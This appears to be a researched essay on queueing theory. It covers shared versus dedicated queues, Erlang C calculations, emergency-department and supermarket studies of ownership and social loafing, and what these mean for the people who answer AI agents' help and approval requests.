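# Why shared queues can make human workers slower or less careful, and what this means for people who oversee AI agents

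## What pooling a queue means and how much waiting it saves

Queueing theory is the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines. Managers of call centres, hospitals and shops use it to work out how many staff they need and how customers should line up. A *server* is whoever does the work, such as a physician, a cashier, a call-centre agent or a document reviewer. A *job* is whatever the server works on, such as a patient or a phone call.

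When several servers do the same kind of work, a manager can queue the jobs in two ways. A *dedicated queue* is a line of jobs for one particular server. A *pooled queue*, or shared queue, is one line for several servers, and the job at the front goes to whichever server is free first. According to Cao, He and colleagues (2020) in *To Pool or Not to Pool*, dedicated queues are common at supermarkets, immigration checkpoints and toll stations, while pooled queues are common in call centres, emergency departments and outpatient clinics.

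The time a server spends on one job is the *service time*. A job's *time in system* is its service time plus the wait beforehand, which in an emergency department is roughly the length of stay. A server's *load*, written ρ (rho), is the share of its capacity that arriving work takes up. A cashier who could serve 20 customers an hour and gets 15 has a load of 75%.

In theory, pooling a queue shortens waits without extra staff. But people sometimes work more slowly or less carefully when no one worker is responsible for the queue.

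Organizations where several people oversee AI agents must now also choose whether a given agent's requests go to a particular person or into a common line. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a purchasing system. Sometimes the agent sends a *help request*, which is a question or a request for approval that goes to a human. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an "escalate" operation that suspends the agent until a person, or some other authority, responds. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several coding agents that work for one developer. Two of them may need the developer at the same moment, and an agent can keep searching for the answer while its question waits. In both cases, the request is a job and the human who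 answers it, the *overseer*, is a server.

### Why a shared line is faster

With dedicated queues, one server can sit idle while jobs pile up in front of a colleague. With a pooled queue, no server is idle while a job is waiting, which Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021), in *Pooled vs. Dedicated Queues when Customers Are Delay-Sensitive*, give as the basic appeal of pooling. Telephone engineers had long relied on the same intuition. Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing For Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, start with one group of ten telephone lines and another of eight. A call can fail in one group while lines are free in the other, so a single group of 18 should lose fewer calls. Smith and Whitt were also the first to prove that combining queues lowers the average wait if the servers are identical and the jobs all need the same kind of service.

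Suppose five reviewers answer help requests from AI agents. Each receives an average of eight requests an hour and takes an average of six minutes per request. A reviewer could therefore finish ten an hour, so the load is 80%.

For one server with a dedicated queue, the average time in system is

1/(μ − λ)

where μ (mu) is the number of jobs the server can finish in an hour of uninterrupted work and λ (lambda) is the number that arrive in an hour. Here it is 1/(10 − 8), or half an hour. Six of those 30 minutes are service and 24 are waiting. *Pooled vs. Separate Queues* (2026), an online explainer, writes the same formula as 1/(μ(1 − ρ)), which makes the role of the load easier to see: as ρ gets close to 1 the time in system grows without limit.

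The figure is half an hour, even though the reviewer is free a fifth of the time, because requests come in bunches and some take much longer than six minutes to review. The reviewer cannot save the idle minutes of a quiet spell for the next busy one.

For several servers who share a line, the calculation needs the probability that an arriving job finds all of them busy. The Erlang C formula, which bears the name of the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang, gives that probability. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, describe the model behind it as the simplest and most widely used one in call-centre management. The formula is

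C = B / (A + B)

A = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + Rᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

B = (Rᴺ/N!) × 1/(1 − ρ)

C is the probability that a job has to wait, and N is the number of servers. R, the offered load, is total arrivals per hour divided by μ. It measures the arriving work by how many servers it would keep constantly busy, which in the example is 40/10 = 4 reviewers. The load on each server, ρ, is R/N. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A and B are shorthand. A adds up the relative likelihoods of all the situations in which at least one server is free, and B does the same for those in which none is.

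The average wait is then

C / (N(μ − λ))

with λ still the number of arrivals per server. For the five reviewers, A is 34.3 and B is 42.7, so C is about 0.554. Dividing by 5 × (10 − 8) gives 0.0554 hours, or 3.3 minutes. With the six minutes of service, a request spends about 9.3 minutes in the system instead of 30. Nobody works any faster, and each reviewer is still busy 80% of the time.

Most of that saving comes from shorter waits rather than fewer of them. With dedicated queues 80% of requests have to wait, and with a pooled queue 55% still do. But a request that finds its own dedicated reviewer busy waits 30 minutes on average, while a request in a pooled queue that finds all five reviewers busy waits six, because all five take requests from the same queue. Pooling makes this possible by using reviewers' idle time. With dedicated queues, at least one of the five reviewers has nothing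 to do while a request waits for somebody else about two-thirds of the time.

The same formulas, applied to other loads with service still at six minutes, give these averages:

| Load | Requests per reviewer per hour | Time in system, dedicated | Time in system, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 12 min | 6.3 min |
| 80% | 8 | 30 min | 9.3 min |
| 90% | 9 | 60 min | 15.2 min |
| 95% | 9.5 | 120 min | 27.1 min |

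The number of minutes pooling saves is small when reviewers have time to spare and grows large as they get busier. At 95% load, the pooled team still returns its answers slightly sooner than the team with dedicated queues does at 80%.

Even very small teams can get much of the gain. Van Dijk and van der Sluis (2008), in *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers*, show that for two identical servers the pooled wait is ρ/(1 + ρ) times the dedicated one. Since the load ρ is below 1, that is always less than half. If two reviewers at 80% load shared a queue, the average wait would fall from 24 minutes to 10.7. With five reviewers, it would fall to the 3.3 minutes given above.

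Waits of this size can decide whether it is any use for an AI agent to ask a human. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents while they run, applies the Erlang C formula to agents' requests for a human ruling. In the worked example, a purchasing agent's orders of €50,000 or more stop until a manager decides, and lapse if no decision comes within 600 seconds. Besanson counts human oversight as ineffective when the average wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone. If that time were also ten minutes for the five reviewers, their dedicated queues, with a 24-minute wait, would fail the test and the pooled queue would pass it easily. But a queue can pass on its average wait and still produce many late answers. If requests stayed in line however late they were, 72% would still lack an answer after ten minutes with dedicated queues, and 36% with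 a pooled one.

The comparison also makes dedicated queues look somewhat worse than they need to be, because it assumes that each request goes to its reviewer however long that reviewer's line is. A dispatcher who sends every new request to the shortest line would avoid much of the idleness and still give each request an owner from the start. Cao and colleagues cite a proof by Gupta and Walton (2019) that under this rule, in one class of large and heavily loaded systems, the average time in system is at most 14% longer than with a pooled queue. The 14% bound does not apply directly to five reviewers, because they are not a large system. Still, sending requests to the shortest line would probably close a good part of the gap between 30 minutes and 9.3 without pooling.

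### When pooling fails although everyone works as before

Pooling can lengthen the average wait when jobs differ greatly in length, even if the servers behave exactly as the theory assumes. Van Dijk and van der Sluis describe two call-centre agents, one handling one-minute calls and the other ten-minute calls. Fifty short calls and five long ones arrive each hour, so each agent has a load of 83%. With separate lines, short calls wait 2.5 minutes on average and long ones 25, for an overall average of 4.55 minutes. When both agents take calls of both kinds from one line, the average wait rises to 6.15 minutes for everyone, because the short calls, which make up about nine in ten, can now get stuck behind long ones. For two servers with equal workloads and calls of fixed length, pooling is sure to lower the average wait only if the long calls last no more than about five times as long as the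 short ones.

Help requests could easily differ by more than that. A reviewer may need seconds to approve a single command and half an hour to check a plan. The example's six-minute average allows for some variation, but it treats all requests as one kind of work. A team with two distinct kinds might do better with a separate line for each.

Whether pooling looks better can also depend on how you measure waiting. Cao and colleagues simulate a call centre with 100 servers and 20% more demand than it can handle, where callers hang up when they lose patience. When each new caller joins the shortest dedicated queue, 55% wait no more than 20 seconds, compared with 37% in a pooled queue. But the average wait a caller would face is longer with dedicated queues, at 61 seconds rather than 44, because callers who don't find a free server have to wait for someone else's whole call to finish. A manager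 whose contract specifies a share of calls to be answered within 20 seconds would therefore prefer dedicated queues, despite the longer average wait.

The standard formulas assume that everyone who turns up stays. Sunar and colleagues analyse customers who can see how long the line is and leave if the wait is not worth it to them. Those who join consider their own wait but ignore the delay they add for the people behind them. Pooling can then raise the average time in system so much that customers as a group are worse off, counting the value of the service minus the cost of waiting. This happens when demand is high relative to capacity and the service is worth a lot compared with the cost of waiting for it. In some of their numerical cases, pooling eliminates more than 95% of the customers' total benefit. The result depends on the line being visible and on nobody controlling entry. If a planner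 can set a suitable fee for each arrangement, pooling is better again.

An agent that must have approval before it acts has to ask and wait, but the agents in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* can search again instead of asking, and can withdraw a question if they find the answer first. For agents like these, changing how requests queue could also change how many requests there are.

### The assumption of a fixed working speed

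The five-reviewer calculation uses the same μ, ten requests per reviewer in an hour of uninterrupted work, whether the reviewers have separate queues or share one. Gans and colleagues include this assumption in their conditions for Erlang C, which require service times to be independent of each other and of everything else in the system. Wang and Zhou, in *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, consider this independence plausible for machines but problematic for people.

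Work on AI oversight has adopted the assumption along with the formulas. Besanson gives the human operators a fixed service rate. Wang and Rachev (2026) do the same in *Operating Imperfect AI*, which models the experts who receive an AI system's difficult cases as one pooled queue. In their model, the AI system can become less reliable over time, and the manager should send fewer cases to the experts as the backlog grows, but the experts work at the same average speed throughout.

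If reviewers take longer over each request when they share a line, μ falls, the load rises, and the pooled figure of 9.3 minutes is too low. The formulas also don't measure care, so a reviewer who catches a dangerous command counts the same as one who approves it if both take six minutes.

In *Perspectives on Queues*, an early published objection to pooling, Rothkopf and Rech (1987) argued that combining queues, especially queues of people, can sometimes be counterproductive. Their reasons included higher costs and longer service times in the combined queue, as well as customers' reactions and jockeying, or switching between lines. Jockeying weakens the case for pooling in the same way that good routing does. If waiting customers move to any server who comes free, no server stays idle for long, so pooling saves less waiting and even a small slowdown in service could outweigh the benefit.

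Rothkopf and Rech's last reason was that nobody had published a study measuring a service before and after it combined its queues, so the case for pooling people rested on calculations like the one above. They had no measurements either, so their claim about service times remained a conjecture until later researchers, including Wang and Zhou, timed people at work and found slowdowns.

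## Ownership of waiting patients: the emergency-department evidence

In August 2008 an emergency department in northern California switched from a pooled queue to dedicated ones. The switch allowed the kind of before-and-after measurement that Rothkopf and Rech had found missing, although they had written about combining queues rather than splitting one. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2015), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, compared patient records from 2007 to 2010 and found that people waited less and left sooner with dedicated queues, whereas the standard formulas predict longer waits.

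Song and colleagues credit *ownership*, which here means a worker's sense that a job is theirs to finish, even while it is still waiting. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Song imagined a physician who notices twelve people waiting and thinks, "I should really get to them. They belong to me."

Ownership is different from legal responsibility. A hospital can owe a duty of care to everyone in its waiting room before any physician thinks of a particular patient as their own. Ownership is also different from a financial incentive. The physicians in this department earned a flat rate per shift before and after the change, with nothing extra for more treatment or longer hours, so nobody made money by speeding up. They may have gained time, however, because a physician with a fixed list of patients to finish gets home sooner by working faster.

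### How the department split its queue

The department had 41 beds, up to nine hallway trolleys and two to five physicians on duty, according to a December 2013 draft of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* by Song, Tucker and Murrell. A triage nurse graded each arrival for urgency on a five-level scale. The more urgent patients went to the main area, which usually had four physicians, and the less urgent ones to a Rapid Care Area with one.

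Before the change, patients for the main area returned to the waiting room without an assigned physician. When a bed came free, the nurse gave it to the most urgent patient and only then assigned a physician. The nurse went through the physicians in a set order, regardless of how busy each was. The department had adopted this rotation to stop physicians from picking the easier patients.

From August 2008, the nurse assigned each patient to a physician at triage, using the same rotation. At the same time, each physician in the main area was given six beds and two hallway trolleys to manage, and two designated nurses to work with. The computer screen listing a physician's patients also began to include those still in the waiting room. The department expected more patients in the coming years and wanted physicians to feel accountable for how quickly people moved through.

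The nurse kept to the rotation even when one physician had patients waiting and another had an empty bed and no one waiting. A physician called the first period "a rocky road" because people sometimes sat in the waiting room while beds were open, a kind of idleness that pooling prevents.

### How much faster patients left

A hospital changes in many ways over three years, so a difference between results before and after the new queues could have other causes. Song and colleagues therefore used the Rapid Care Area as a comparison group, because its physician still received patients only when an examination room was ready for them. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison area from the change in the main area over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both areas equally.

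In the published paper, Song and colleagues report that the average length of stay fell by 17% relative to the comparison area, or 39 minutes for a patient of medium severity. The average wait fell by 9%, or four minutes. Song told Knowledge at Wharton that the department could see about 30 more patients a day with the same resources.

The December 2013 draft, which covers 231,081 patients and 40 physicians, gives a smaller reduction in length of stay of 10%, or 32 minutes. The two versions probably measure different parts of a visit. Length of stay in the draft includes the wait, because it runs from arrival until discharge or until the physician requests a ward bed. Song and colleagues also timed the parts separately. The wait fell by 8.5% and the time from the start of a physician's care fell by 17.4%, which match the published 9% and 17%. In the interview, Song gave the total saving as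 40 to 45 minutes, about the sum of the 39 and four minutes. If this reading is right, the published 17% applies to the time after the wait, and the percentage for the whole visit was smaller.

The draft's estimates of the effect on the whole visit under other assumptions range from 7%, when adjusted only for how urgent the patients were, to 14%, when the time spent waiting for a ward bed is included.

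Roughly half of the 17% comes from a slowdown in the comparison area, the Rapid Care Area. According to the draft, care there took about 9% longer after August 2008, although nobody had changed how its physician received patients. Care in the main area got only about 9% faster. Subtracting the comparison area's trend is right if something was slowing down the whole department. But Song and colleagues suggest that managers may have concentrated on the main area at the expense of the other one. In that case, the reform itself caused the slowdown, and subtracting the trend makes dedicated queues look better than they were.

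Waits are hard to interpret for a different reason. They fell by about 17% in the Rapid Care Area and by roughly a quarter in the main area, so something besides the new queues was shortening them. At least in the main area, wards may have helped by taking admitted patients sooner. Before the change, these patients spent an average of five hours in the emergency department after the physician requested a ward bed, compared with two and a half hours afterwards. Emergency physicians have little control over this delay, but shortening it frees beds. The draft's estimates adjust for a steady trend over time and for the number of physicians on duty, but not for how long admitted patients waited for a ward bed, so some of the four-minute reduction may have nothing to do with ownership.

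### Whether patients got less care

Physicians can shorten stays by skipping tests, or by admitting patients to a ward to get them out of the department. Song and colleagues checked for both in the draft. They found no significant change, relative to the Rapid Care Area, in main-area patients' chances of having a laboratory test, having an X-ray or being admitted to hospital. The odds of dying in the emergency department fell by more than half in the main area, although this was a simple before-and-after comparison. The share of patients who came back within 48 hours was 2.92% before the change and 2.85% after it. The share who came back within seven days was 6.56% before and 6.53% after.

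These checks would probably reveal a large drop in care but could easily miss a modest one. The records showed only whether a patient had any laboratory test, so a physician who ordered one test when three were needed would look the same as one who ordered all three. Few people die in an emergency department, so deaths are a crude measure. The return rates covered the whole department, including the area that had not changed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on clinical outcomes beyond such proxies. The study is therefore much better evidence about speed than about care.

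### Several changes at once

The case for ownership rests mainly on interviews and observation. Song described physicians who phoned the laboratory for test results instead of waiting, because a discharge would free a bed for their next patient. One physician said of speeding things up under the old system, "I wasn't in control so I didn't do much." The same physician had often been idle but had no way to bring in more patients from the waiting room.

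Song shadowed staff for 86 hours in the summer of 2012, four years after the change, so physicians described the old system from memory. Nobody measured ownership itself before or after the change.

The physician's remark is about control as much as ownership. Under the old system, when a physician emptied a bed, it went to the next patient in line, and the next physician in the rotation got that patient. Under the new one, the physician could use the bed for somebody already on their own list. This could speed up care even if physicians felt no differently about the people waiting. So could having regular nurses, or a screen that let physicians plan ahead. Song told Knowledge at Wharton that dedicated queues might not make much difference if physicians could not see how many patients were waiting. If so, the new screen may have been essential. The hospital introduced these features together,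 though later experiments by Song and colleagues separate some of them.

In an earlier draft, *The Impact of Pooling on Throughput Time in Discretionary Work Settings* (March 2013), Song, Tucker and Murrell tried to separate the effect of sharing patients from the effect of sharing nurses. They reasoned that fast physicians might take up more than their share of the nurses' time and delay everyone else, and they found that, before the change, stays were longer when a physician worked alongside a fast colleague. They attributed a saving of 22 minutes to designated nurses and 28 minutes to the end of shared patients.

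The second figure, 28 minutes, comes from comparing the main area with the Rapid Care Area. The main area had new arrangements for beds and nurses as well as for patients, so the figure reflects the combined effect of all three changes, not the effect of sharing patients alone. By December Song and colleagues had dropped the division, and in the new estimates the presence of a fast colleague had no detectable effect on length of stay. They also described the nursing teams as looser than they had described them in March. Because of breaks and different shift times, a physician usually worked with more than two nurses during a shift.

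### A pool without the main advantage of pooling

Unlike a textbook pool, the department's old system could send a patient to a busy physician while another physician was idle, because the nurse followed the rotation. Song and colleagues make this clear in the published abstract, which describes a pooled and a dedicated system with the same "fairness constraint".

Rotation makes dedicated queues faster than the textbook kind because it spreads arrivals evenly. In the earlier example of five reviewers at 80% load, a request would spend an average of about 19 minutes in the system if new requests went to the reviewers in strict rotation. The average would be 30 minutes with ordinary dedicated queues and 9.3 with a true pool. So the hospital's old system lacked much of the advantage of pooling, and its new one avoided part of the usual delay of dedicated queues. The study doesn't show whether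 the new system would have beaten a pool in which free physicians called in the next patient themselves.

Length of stay also differs from the service time in the formulas. An emergency physician looks after several patients at once, and each spends much of the visit waiting for a nurse, a scan or a result. A physician can shorten a visit by following up on a result, without examining anyone faster. A 17% fall in the time from the start of care to discharge therefore doesn't mean physicians could handle 17% more patients.

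### Whether physicians could gain by going slowly

In both 2013 drafts, Song and colleagues gave a different main explanation, social loafing, which is the tendency to put less effort into shared work than into one's own. They looked for it near the end of shifts. Physicians received no new patients in their last two hours, so that they could finish treating the ones they had. Under the old system, physicians who slowed down before this cut-off could leave people in the waiting room for the next physician. The new system had already assigned those people to particular physicians, so slowing down no longer passed them on to someone else.

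Wang and Zhou argue that loafing cannot explain the result because, under the rotation, the work a physician received did not depend on how fast that physician worked. They think it more plausible that physicians felt more ownership and managed the flow of patients more actively.

But the rotation only determined which physician got the next patient. Before August 2008, a patient entered the rotation when a bed came free, so a physician who kept patients longer also kept new patients from entering it. Suppose the waiting room is full, four physicians are on duty, and one of them delays four discharges until after the cut-off. Four fewer patients get a bed in time, and one of those four would have gone to the slow physician. This gives physicians a weak incentive to delay discharges, so Wang and Zhou's argument is slightly overstated.

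After the change, a physician who kept beds full delayed only patients already assigned to them. How strongly this discouraged slow work depends on what physicians had to do before leaving at the end of a shift, and the drafts differ on that. In March, Song and colleagues wrote that physicians had to stay until they had finished with every assigned patient, even those still in the waiting room. In December, they wrote that a physician could also leave a care plan for the remaining patients, which means some work could still pass to the next shift.

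The evidence for loafing in the December draft is weak. Song and colleagues compared how many patients physicians discharged per hour in the last four hours of a shift. After the change, the rate rose by 0.12 in the final two hours, and by 0.05 more than that in the two hours before the cut-off, when they expected loafing to have been worst. The extra 0.05 is one more patient in about 20 hours of work. The discharge rate is also a crude measure of effort, because a physician eventually discharges everyone the nurse assigns, whether quickly or slowly.

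Slowing down just before the cut-off could hardly explain the 10% fall in the average stay. Shifts lasted almost ten hours, with new patients arriving in the first eight. If the old system had slowed care only in the two hours before the cut-off, it would have affected about a quarter of patients, and their stays would have had to fall by about 40% to bring the overall average down by 10%. Physicians may have loafed throughout their shifts, but we could learn little about that from the end-of-shift comparison. The published explanation, which emphasizes ownership and managing flow, seems more convincing, although the hospital data cannot separate the two.

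Chan (2015), in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, found that emergency physicians accept fewer patients as the end of a shift approaches. They also spend less time on the late patients they accept, and those patients' care costs more. Chan weighed physicians' time against these costs and concluded that they turn away roughly the right number of patients. A rule that makes physicians finish with everyone on their list could shorten stays partly by hurrying the last few patients.

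### A department where sharing made physicians faster

In another emergency department, physicians got faster when they began dividing patients among themselves instead of having a nurse assign them (Chan, 2016, *Teamwork and Moral Hazard*). Patients' stays were 11–15% shorter under the new system, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians*, which says the study covered 380,699 patients over six years.

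*Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians* (Chan, 2014), an earlier version of the study, describes a department with two areas, Alpha and Bravo, each with up to two physicians. In Alpha, the physicians had always shared the beds and agreed between themselves who would take each new patient. In Bravo, each physician at first had their own beds, so the triage nurse chose the physician by choosing the bed. In March 2010, Bravo's physicians began to share beds as well. Staffing, pay and the rest of the process stayed the same, and the department's staff did not regard the change as important.

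Chan measured length of stay from a patient's arrival in one of the two areas to the physician's discharge order. It fell by 11–13% in most versions of the estimate and by 15% in one, or roughly 20 to 25 minutes per patient. The department later reversed the policy for both areas in May 2011. It found that efficiency suffered and went back to sharing in January 2012. The reversal is weaker evidence because the department opened a third area at the same time.

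Chan attributes the difference to what he calls foot-dragging, in which physicians hold on to old patients to avoid getting new ones. This can work because a nurse in another room cannot easily tell how busy a physician is and has to go by the number of patients on the physician's list. It is harder to mislead a colleague in the same area, who can better see how busy the physician is.

To test this, Chan examined how the length of patients' stays changed as the waiting room filled. People in the waiting room did not yet belong to either area, so they added nothing to a physician's current work and only made it more likely that a discharge would bring a new patient. Under nurse assignment, each additional person waiting was associated with 0.6% longer stays. When physicians shared the beds, the number waiting made no difference. If crowding had only delayed scans and test results, stays should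 have lengthened under both systems. After Chan accounted for foot-dragging, no significant difference between the systems remained.

Physicians' foot-dragging also depended on whether a colleague could see them. Under nurse assignment, they responded about five times as strongly to a filling waiting room when they were alone in their area, with another physician elsewhere in the department, than when a colleague shared their area. The same thing happened in the shared area when only one physician was there, because that physician again got every patient the nurse sent. Foot-dragging disappeared when only one physician was working in the whole department and had no colleague to leave patients to. This pattern is hard to explain by fatigue or overload alone.

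Sharing could have caused a different delay, with each physician waiting for the other to take the next patient. Chan found no sign that physicians took longer to write the first order for a new patient. He also found no significant change in deaths within 30 days, admissions, return visits, tests or costs. The estimate for deaths is imprecise, though. It could rule out a rise of 0.8 percentage points, but a smaller rise could still be large relative to the 2% of patients who died.

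### What sharing does to effort

Chan's result contradicts the general claim that people work less hard when they share work. It doesn't directly contradict the Californian result, because neither of the systems he studied assigned waiting patients to individual physicians. Bravo's physicians owned only beds before March 2010, and they became faster when they gave them up. The Californian physicians became faster after getting their own beds as well as their own patients in 2008, so owning beds evidently isn't enough to make physicians work quickly.

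The difference probably comes from what happened when a physician emptied a bed. In Bravo, the nurse could fill it with a patient who might otherwise have gone to a colleague, so a physician who finished early could get extra work. In California after the change, the next patient was already on the physician's list, so finishing early only meant seeing that patient sooner.

| Department and system | When a patient gets a physician | Who decides | Can a slow physician avoid patients? | Stays |
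|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, before August 2008 | When a bed is free | Nurse, in rotation | A little | Longer |
| Song and colleagues, after August 2008 | At triage | Nurse, in rotation | Hardly | Shorter |
| Chan, own beds | When the nurse picks a bed | Nurse | Yes | Longer |
| Chan, shared beds | After reaching the area | The two physicians | Hardly, if a colleague is there | Shorter |

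In both departments, patients stayed longer under the system that made it easier for physicians to leave patients to colleagues by working slowly. The Californian department weakened the incentive to work slowly by assigning patients before a bed was free. Chan's department weakened it by letting physicians who could see each other working decide who took each patient. Stays can also be shortened without giving physicians that choice, since Traub and colleagues found shorter stays when a department replaced self-assignment with rotation.

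Incentives may not fully explain the change in California, where slow work had saved physicians so little even under the old system. Physicians there also describe doing things they had not done before, such as chasing results, and ownership explains that better than a slightly weaker reason to stall. Chan's teams were very small. Two physicians working side by side can easily notice when one is stalling, but ten people, or people working in different places, may not.

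If ownership works by leading people to manage their queue, it should matter less to workers who have nothing to manage. Song told Knowledge at Wharton that pooled queues are probably still more efficient for workers with little discretion over how they work. But the supermarket cashiers in Wang and Zhou's study, who couldn't control the flow of customers and had no test results to chase, were also slower when they shared a line.

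## Social loafing when several workers share one line

Wang and Zhou attribute the cashiers' slowness to social loafing, which means putting less effort into shared work. Psychologists first measured loafing in people pulling ropes and shouting, which are little like serving customers from a queue.

### What loafing is and when it happens

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) named the effect social loafing in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. They started from Ringelmann's old measurements of workers pulling on a rope. One person pulling alone averaged 63 kg. Eight people together pulled 248 kg, about half the total expected from eight people pulling separately.

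People pulling a rope together can fall short of their combined solo strength even if everyone tries just as hard, because they may pull at slightly different moments or in different directions. Latané and colleagues describe how Ingham and colleagues (1974) ruled out this explanation by blindfolding people and leading them to believe that others were pulling too, although each person always pulled alone. People pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner and at 85% when they believed they had two or more.

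Latané and colleagues then had groups of six male students clap and cheer as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time. Pairs made 71% of the noise expected from their solo performances, groups of four made 51%, and groups of six made 40%. In a second experiment, the experimenters used blindfolds and headphones to convince a student that he was shouting with others when he was alone. His effort fell to 82% with one imagined partner and 74% with five, according to Psychology Notes HQ's *Social Loafing*. So loafing probably caused less than half of the 60% loss in real groups of six. Poor timing and sound waves that cancelled each other out would account for the rest.

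Latané and colleagues suggest that people in a group share the pressure to perform, so when an experimenter asks six people to shout, each feels only part of the demand.

Karau and Williams (1993) later reviewed 78 studies of loafing. People loafed more when they lacked *identifiability*, meaning that nobody could evaluate their individual output. They also loafed more when they were *dispensable*, meaning that their contribution duplicated what others would supply anyway, so the job would get done, or seemed likely to, whether or not they tried. Both conditions hold in a shouting group, because the sound meter records only the total and one quiet voice hardly changes it. But a worker can be both identifiable and dispensable. For example, volunteers who initial every envelope they fill are easy to identify, yet each knows that the others would finish the stack.

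*Free-riders* leave shared work to others because they expect others to do it. Loafing need not involve this reasoning, and the shouting students gained only some rest for their voices. Free-riders should respond to pay and to the prospect of retaliation from colleagues, and they may carry on even when everyone knows what they are doing. Wang and Zhou use both names for one effect, but they describe cashiers slowing down so that less of the shared work comes to them, which fits free-riding better.

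Shouting also differs from serving a queue because the voices merge into one sound, whereas each customer in a shared line is served by one cashier. Cashiers therefore don't need to coordinate their efforts, and their output stays separate, but they share the work still to come. The tasks in the early experiments also rewarded sheer quantity. Latané and colleagues distinguish such tasks from those in which precision matters most, so their results don't show whether people who share work make more mistakes.

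### Cashiers in a Shanghai supermarket

In the supermarket that Wang and Zhou studied, some tills had their own line and others stood in pairs that shared one. The two kinds were placed alternately to make good use of the space. In each shift, the managers assigned cashiers to tills at random.

Wang and Zhou used surveillance video from 5 and 7 June 2014. Two research assistants separately timed each customer's arrival and departure, and a third settled any disagreement. Wang and Zhou then matched the times to the till records, which listed what each customer bought and which cashier served them. This gave them data on 4,305 transactions, 3,245 from dedicated lines and 1,060 from shared ones.

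On average a transaction took 80.1 seconds in a shared line and 76.4 in a dedicated one. The baskets were nearly identical, with about six scanned items and one that the cashier had to weigh. The difference in time is the net result of several opposing effects.

One effect of a shared line is what Wang and Zhou call loafing. Whichever cashier finishes first gets the next customer, so working fast brings more work. A cashier with a dedicated line has to serve everyone who has joined it, however fast they work. Slow service may still put off new customers, who can see the line growing, but this gives cashiers a reason to work slowly with either kind of line, and the shared line adds a second reason.

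The cashiers' pay gave them a reason to work faster. They earned a monthly salary plus a bonus for each transaction, so the next customer meant more money as well as more work. Wang and Zhou call this incentive the competition effect. They could measure only the sum of this effect and loafing, which they call the *direct effect* of the shared line. If the bonus were large enough, the competition effect should outweigh loafing, and the shared line should make people faster. Wang and Zhou give the example of salespeople on high commission, who have reason to finish with one customer quickly to get the next.

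The *queue-length effect* comes from the number of people waiting. In dedicated lines, service was about 8.4% shorter with one person waiting than with none. It was another 6.5% shorter with a second person waiting, and another 4.6% with a third. Customers may account for part of this, since waiting gives them time to get out their money. The shared lines in this shop were longer than the dedicated ones, with an average of 1.6 people waiting rather than 1.3, although queueing formulas predict shorter lines when servers pool. Customers could choose their line, and they presumably knew that one with two cashiers moves faster. The longer lines then put pressure on the cashiers who shared them to work faster.

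Wang and Zhou report that service was about 10.7% faster in dedicated lines than in shared lines of the same length. When they included the effect of shared lines being longer, the difference shrank to 6.86%. In an analysis using seconds instead of percentages, the differences were about ten and six seconds. The results hardly changed when they kept only the 2,780 transactions by cashiers observed at both kinds of line, so the difference was not simply due to slower cashiers working the shared lines.

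The larger figure, 10.7%, is strictly the gap between the two kinds of line when nobody is waiting. In Wang and Zhou's equation, the gap can vary with the number of people waiting, and at the shop's average of 1.4 it is about 8% by the same estimates. Wang and Zhou treat the gap as constant because the variation was not statistically significant.

### Whether the cashiers were loafing

Because cashiers have so little discretion, Wang and Zhou conclude that whatever slowed them down was loafing. There are at least two other candidates.

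When only one till of a pair was open, Wang and Zhou counted its line as dedicated. They also adjusted for permanent differences between tills, which means each till was compared only with itself. Tills that always had their own line never changed type, so they provide no information about the effect of sharing. The measured gap therefore comes from comparing paired tills when both were open with paired tills when one was closed.

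This comparison is fairer in one respect, because the till and its surroundings are the same. But closing the second till removes the colleague as well as the shared line. Wang and Zhou argue that neighbours' influence on each other should cancel out, since tills with their own lines also stood in groups of two. That argument doesn't work for a comparison within the paired tills, where cashiers chatting between customers would look the same as cashiers loafing.

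The other possible explanation is the time customers take to reach the till. Wang and Zhou timed each customer who had to wait from the moment the previous customer left. The next customer in a dedicated line is already at the till, while the next customer in a shared line may have to notice which cashier is free and walk over. If this took two or three seconds, it would account for a third to a half of the six-second gap without any change in how hard the cashiers worked. Wang and Zhou showed that customers in the two kinds of line bought similar things, but this doesn't rule out a difference in how long they took to reach the till.

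Loafing remains a reasonable explanation for much of the slowdown, and a major strength of the study is that it measured real cashiers at their normal work. But it covered only one shop on two days, with at most two cashiers to a line. People in the shouting experiments loafed more in larger groups, so a line shared by ten might slow people down more than a line shared by two, though nobody has shown this for cashiers. Wang and Zhou also did not measure quality. They say the supermarket demanded very accurate transactions and cashiers almost always delivered them, which left little room for care to vary.

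### A checkout simulated on a computer

Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha (2018), in *Humans Are Not Machines*, used a laboratory, where experimenters can decide who shares a line and what each worker sees. They had first run a pilot study at volleyball games at Purdue University, switching the ticket windows between a single line and parallel ones. Rosokha described the pilot's problem in Purdue University's *In the Queue* (2016). The single line was so long that the ticket sellers could hardly see it, while the parallel lines were in plain view, so changing the structure of the queue also changed how much of it the sellers could see.

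*Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"* (Long and Tong, 2023) describes an experiment in which each participant worked as one of four cashiers and a computer played the other three. Each customer's cart held five items priced from $1 to $5. The participant had to move five sliders to the right prices and submit the cart, repeating this for each new customer for ten minutes. Customers arrived every 5.5 seconds on average and joined either a single line for all four cashiers or the shortest of four parallel lines.

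In the online version, among the 113 people who could see the queue and earned a flat fee of $1.25, the median participant took 18.0 seconds per cart with the single line and 15.6 with parallel lines. The single line made people about 15% slower, a somewhat larger effect than in the supermarket. If the type of line had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.027). Shunko and colleagues also ran the experiment in person at a university laboratory, with consistent results.

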